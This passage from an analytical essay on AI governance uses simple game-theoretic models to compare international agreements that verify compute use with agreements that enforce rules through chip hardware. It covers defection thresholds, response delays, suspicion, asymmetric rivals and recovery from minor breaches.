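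The model also implies that if a catastrophe is likely enough, no advantage makes defecting worthwhile. P(W|D) can't be more than 1, so cooperation is stable whatever its value when U(W)·(1 − P(doom)) < 1. Rearranged, this is

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give the threshold as 1/U(W).

| Value of winning, U(W) | Threshold as published | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
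| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |

The published threshold is too strict when U(W) is below 2 and, more dangerously, too lenient when U(W) is above 2. If U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 40%, a state with more than a 56% chance of winning would defect, but the published version implies that cooperation is always stable. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 figure.

### How stronger denial can make an agreement less stable

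Aarne and Petrie conclude that, in most cases, chips that only report cheating make an agreement steadier than chips that block it, because the outcome of cheating depends on how quickly the other side can respond.

In a verification-based agreement, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects a violation, so the violator's chance of winning, P(W|D), stays fairly close to 0.5. In a ruleset-based agreement, a state might secretly find a way to free its own chips while its rival's chips still obey the rules. The rival then has to find its own way around the rules, because the violator can block any vote to relax them by withholding its signature. The chances of winning in this example are invented, and it sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%.

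| | Verification-based | Ruleset-based, after a secret break |
|---|---|---|
| Violator's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Value of defecting | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Value left to the victim | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Cooperation is worth 1, so only the state with a secret break gains by defecting, and its victim ends up much worse off. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a loss could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to important states.

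This comparison starts with a state that already has a working break, but hardening makes breaks hard to find. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of success, and success would gain the state 0.15 more than cooperating. The search is then worth only 0.015 on average, and if its drawbacks, including the risk of getting caught, outweigh that, the state is better off not searching. Stronger denial therefore makes one-sided breaks rarer but more damaging. The remaining danger comes mainly from states that didn't have to search, perhaps because their engineers planted a weakness while helping to design the chips.

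Verification has the greatest advantage over rulesets when a firmware flaw frees every chip at once, because opening chips one at a time would give the other side time to respond.

### How long does the other side have?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a slow response matters. In Gan's main example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if the follower waited until month 24 to resume, it would need only 5.7 months, even though neither country had visibly advanced.

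As this window shrinks, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring is worth its cost until month 18.9. That cutoff falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart its programme after detecting a violation, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Gan doesn't consider rules built into chips, but they would cause this kind of delay, because the victim would have to free its own chips from the rules before it could race.

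Chips could also make the agreement last longer by making monitoring cheaper. Halving the monitoring cost extends cooperation to month 31.8. So in this model, chips help most when they supply proofs cheaply and leave their owners free to respond. Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the effect of a delay doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### When does prevention matter more than retaliation?

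Retaliation can't deter a violation that would be decisive before anyone could respond. If a few days of forbidden work would let a state win for certain, P(W|D) is 1 however good the verification is. With U(W) at 1.5, cooperation would hold only if P(doom) were above 33%. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification alone would be unstable and dangerous in this case, and that a ruleset would be better. But if verification works almost in real time, a violator might have to gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they didn't consider particularly plausible in April 2025.

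That reply holds only for chips that other states know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as violations require less computing power, an agreement will first become unenforceable against hidden chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Under a verification-based agreement, a state with hidden chips could build up a lead for months. A ruleset would prevent this only if the hidden chips had the mechanism and it still worked.

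Prevention is also better if the victim would be too afraid of a race to retaliate. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher P(doom) always makes cooperation more stable, because they assume that the victim will race after any defection. Gan treats racing as a choice, which is worthwhile only if the influence the victim expects to recover outweighs the extra cost and danger of a two-sided race. In a version of the example where such a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. In this version, the agreement is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

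This undermines even the corrected threshold. Suppose U(W) is 1.5, and P(doom) is 50% if both states race but 20% if only one does. Since 50% is above the 33% threshold, cooperation should be stable whatever the first defector's chance of winning. But if the other state is too frightened to race, the defector wins unless its own project causes a catastrophe, so defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, more than the 1 from cooperating. Chip-enforced rules don't depend on the other state's willingness to race, so they are most useful when leaders most fear a race.

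Petrie and colleagues add that enforcement by chips could restrain actors whom threats don't deter, such as terrorists who don't care about punishment and states powerful enough to withstand it.

### What if the rivals are not alike?

The states in Aarne and Petrie's model have the same values and the same beliefs about risk. Real rivals would each have their own threshold for defecting, and the agreement would last only as long as the more tempted side kept to it. If U(W) is 1.5, a government that thinks a race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe would defect only if its chance of winning were above 95%. For a government that puts the risk at 2%, the threshold would be 68%. The more worried government can't make the agreement safe through its own caution, but it could try to persuade the other with evidence that the risk is higher.

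A state that is already ahead may not want to join an agreement. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it gets from cooperating. The other state has a 20% chance, so racing is worth 0.27 to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions. With these numbers, it gains 0.73 from an agreement, far more than the extra 0.08 the leader needs.

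Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the weaker state can also be the one that refuses to pause. In one of their four scenarios, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while its rival keeps racing because cutting corners on safety is its only chance of overtaking. They also find that the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, so equality doesn't solve the problem. Similarly, Gan finds that if two equal rivals both think a six-month lead would be decisive, the agreement can't start at the baseline monitoring cost.

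The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which would make defecting more tempting. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe exceed anything a state could gain by winning, which makes defecting less tempting. The table shows both effects. Each figure is the highest chance of winning at which a state that could defect first would still cooperate, with P(doom) at 10%.

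| Value of losing | Value of a catastrophe | Limit if winning is worth 1.5 | Limit if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The result depends heavily on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. A government is much harder to deter than the original model implies if it expects to live tolerably under a rival's dominance and doesn't distinguish between catastrophe and defeat. Taking extinction seriously makes a government easier to deter, as long as it believes its rival would respond.

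### How much suspicion can an agreement survive?

A state that prefers cooperation may still defect if it thinks its rival is about to. Roussel and colleagues call this the "Trust" scenario. Aarne and Petrie's model can show how much suspicion it takes to make such a state defect.

Let s be the chance that the rival is about to defect. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, a state's expected payoff from a race is 1.35 times its chance of winning. A state that keeps cooperating gets 1 if its rival also cooperates, or 1.35 × (1 − P(W|D)) if the rival defects first. A state that defects first gets 1.35 × P(W|D). Comparing the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting gives the value of s above which the state would rather defect.

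| First defector's chance of winning | Suspicion needed to make a state defect |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | No amount is enough |
| 0.55 | 66% |
| 0.60 | 41% |
| 0.65 | 23% |
| 0.70 | 9% |

An agreement with P(W|D) at 0.70 is below the original test's limit of 0.74, so it passes. But it would collapse if either state thought there was a 10% chance of betrayal, and rival powers will often be more suspicious than that. This strengthens the case for verification, which reduces suspicion and keeps the advantage of defecting first small.

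*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification stabilises the early stages of an AI race but may trigger a rush to deploy near the end. A state that learns its rival is close to usable general AI may deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything. The paper recommends sharing the winner's gains.

Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing is worth nothing, but the winner must give the loser 0.6. The limit on P(W|D) then rises from 0.56 to 0.64. The loser also has less reason to panic if it believes the winner will share. Petrie and colleagues describe how hardware could make this more believable. A leading state could install its model on chips that its rival controls, giving the rival private access that the leader can't withdraw. The chips would prevent the rival from copying the model or removing its safeguards.

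### Can an agreement combine the two?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, and six combine verification with hardware controls, such as limits on communication between chips or a kill switch.

Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing the work according to what chips can recognise. The rules would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, while developers of other powerful models would share verifiable results from safety tests. This makes sense because a short list of prohibitions is easier to write correctly. If only one side breaks the agreement, a short list also restricts the other side less, since most uses of its chips were never blocked. But the blocked training is probably what that side would need most in a race.

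States could reduce that problem with a release rule, which would lift the restrictions on everyone's chips once inspectors confirmed that one state had escaped them. The victim could then respond almost as quickly as under a verification-based agreement. The rule would have to work without the violator's signature. A forged or mistaken confirmation from the inspectors could also start the race.

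*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting some of each state's chips in data centres controlled by a neutral country or an international body. A state that left the agreement would lose access to them. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if those chips were worth 0.1 to the state, the limit on P(W|D) would rise from 0.74 to 0.81. The arrangement might help more than that, because the state would also have fewer chips to race with. States could build trust by moving chips there gradually and in step. Harack and colleagues warn that such sites have security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and the host country could also come under pressure to hand over the chips.

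They also consider who should issue operating licences. If each state licenses its own chips while the other observes, it can leave the agreement and keep using them. If its rival issues the licences, leaving could make its chips useless. They compare two states that license each other's chips to nuclear powers that are vulnerable to each other. As with a ruleset, however, one state could secretly free its own chips from the controls and then refuse to license its rival's.

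An early agreement would probably have to rely on inspectors and retaliation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give regular data-centre inspections their highest readiness rating, but rate chip mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI as low, meaning that these lack even working prototypes. Proofs from chips aren't ready either. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and proof of how a model was trained as being at the research stage. States could start with inspections, add automatic proofs as these become reliable, and introduce blocking rules last, when they have more reason to trust the hardware.

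### Can the agreement recover from a minor breach?

Aarne and Petrie's model assumes that the agreement ends as soon as anyone discovers a violation. They recognise that real violations would range from refusing an inspection to secretly training a forbidden model. Ending the agreement over a small violation would hurt both sides. In an even race, each state's expected value would fall from 1 to about 0.68, so neither could easily believe the other's threat to restart the race over a few opened chips.

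Whether the agreement survives depends on how much of a lead the violation created and how much trust it destroyed. Suppose inspectors find a small secret data centre that raises the violator's chance of winning a race to 0.60, and the other state now thinks there is a 30% chance that the violator is preparing to defect. The other state would still cooperate, because 30% is below the 41% threshold in the table above. If the data centre had raised the violator's chance of winning to 0.65, the same 30% suspicion would be enough for the other state to stop cooperating.

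Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that has violated the agreement temporarily accept more intrusive inspections, which would make another secret site less likely and a further lead harder to build. Harack and colleagues describe a last resort for disputes that automated checks can't settle. Human assessors would examine the accused state's secret data and report only whether it had complied. To keep them from revealing what they saw, the states might require them to live in isolation afterwards, possibly for years. Harack and colleagues think that this would be unworkable in most situations but that states might accept it to save an important agreement.

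An agreement probably recovers from a violation more easily when chips only verify compliance than when they enforce it. If a state fails to supply proofs for 1,000 chips, its rival can withhold proofs for 1,000 of its own, and both can resume the next day. Harack and colleagues note that frequent checks and quick responses can sustain cooperation even between impatient states. A proportionate response is harder when all chips enforce the same rules, because the victim can't easily relax them for just 1,000 chips.

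Updating a ruleset can also create small breaches. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could delay installing stricter rules until its rivals had installed them, and would then be the only one still able to break them. Chips that report which version they are running would reveal the delay, and the state could correct it by installing the update. But if the state has opened its chips, an update can't restore the rules, so its rivals would want it to destroy or replace those chips.
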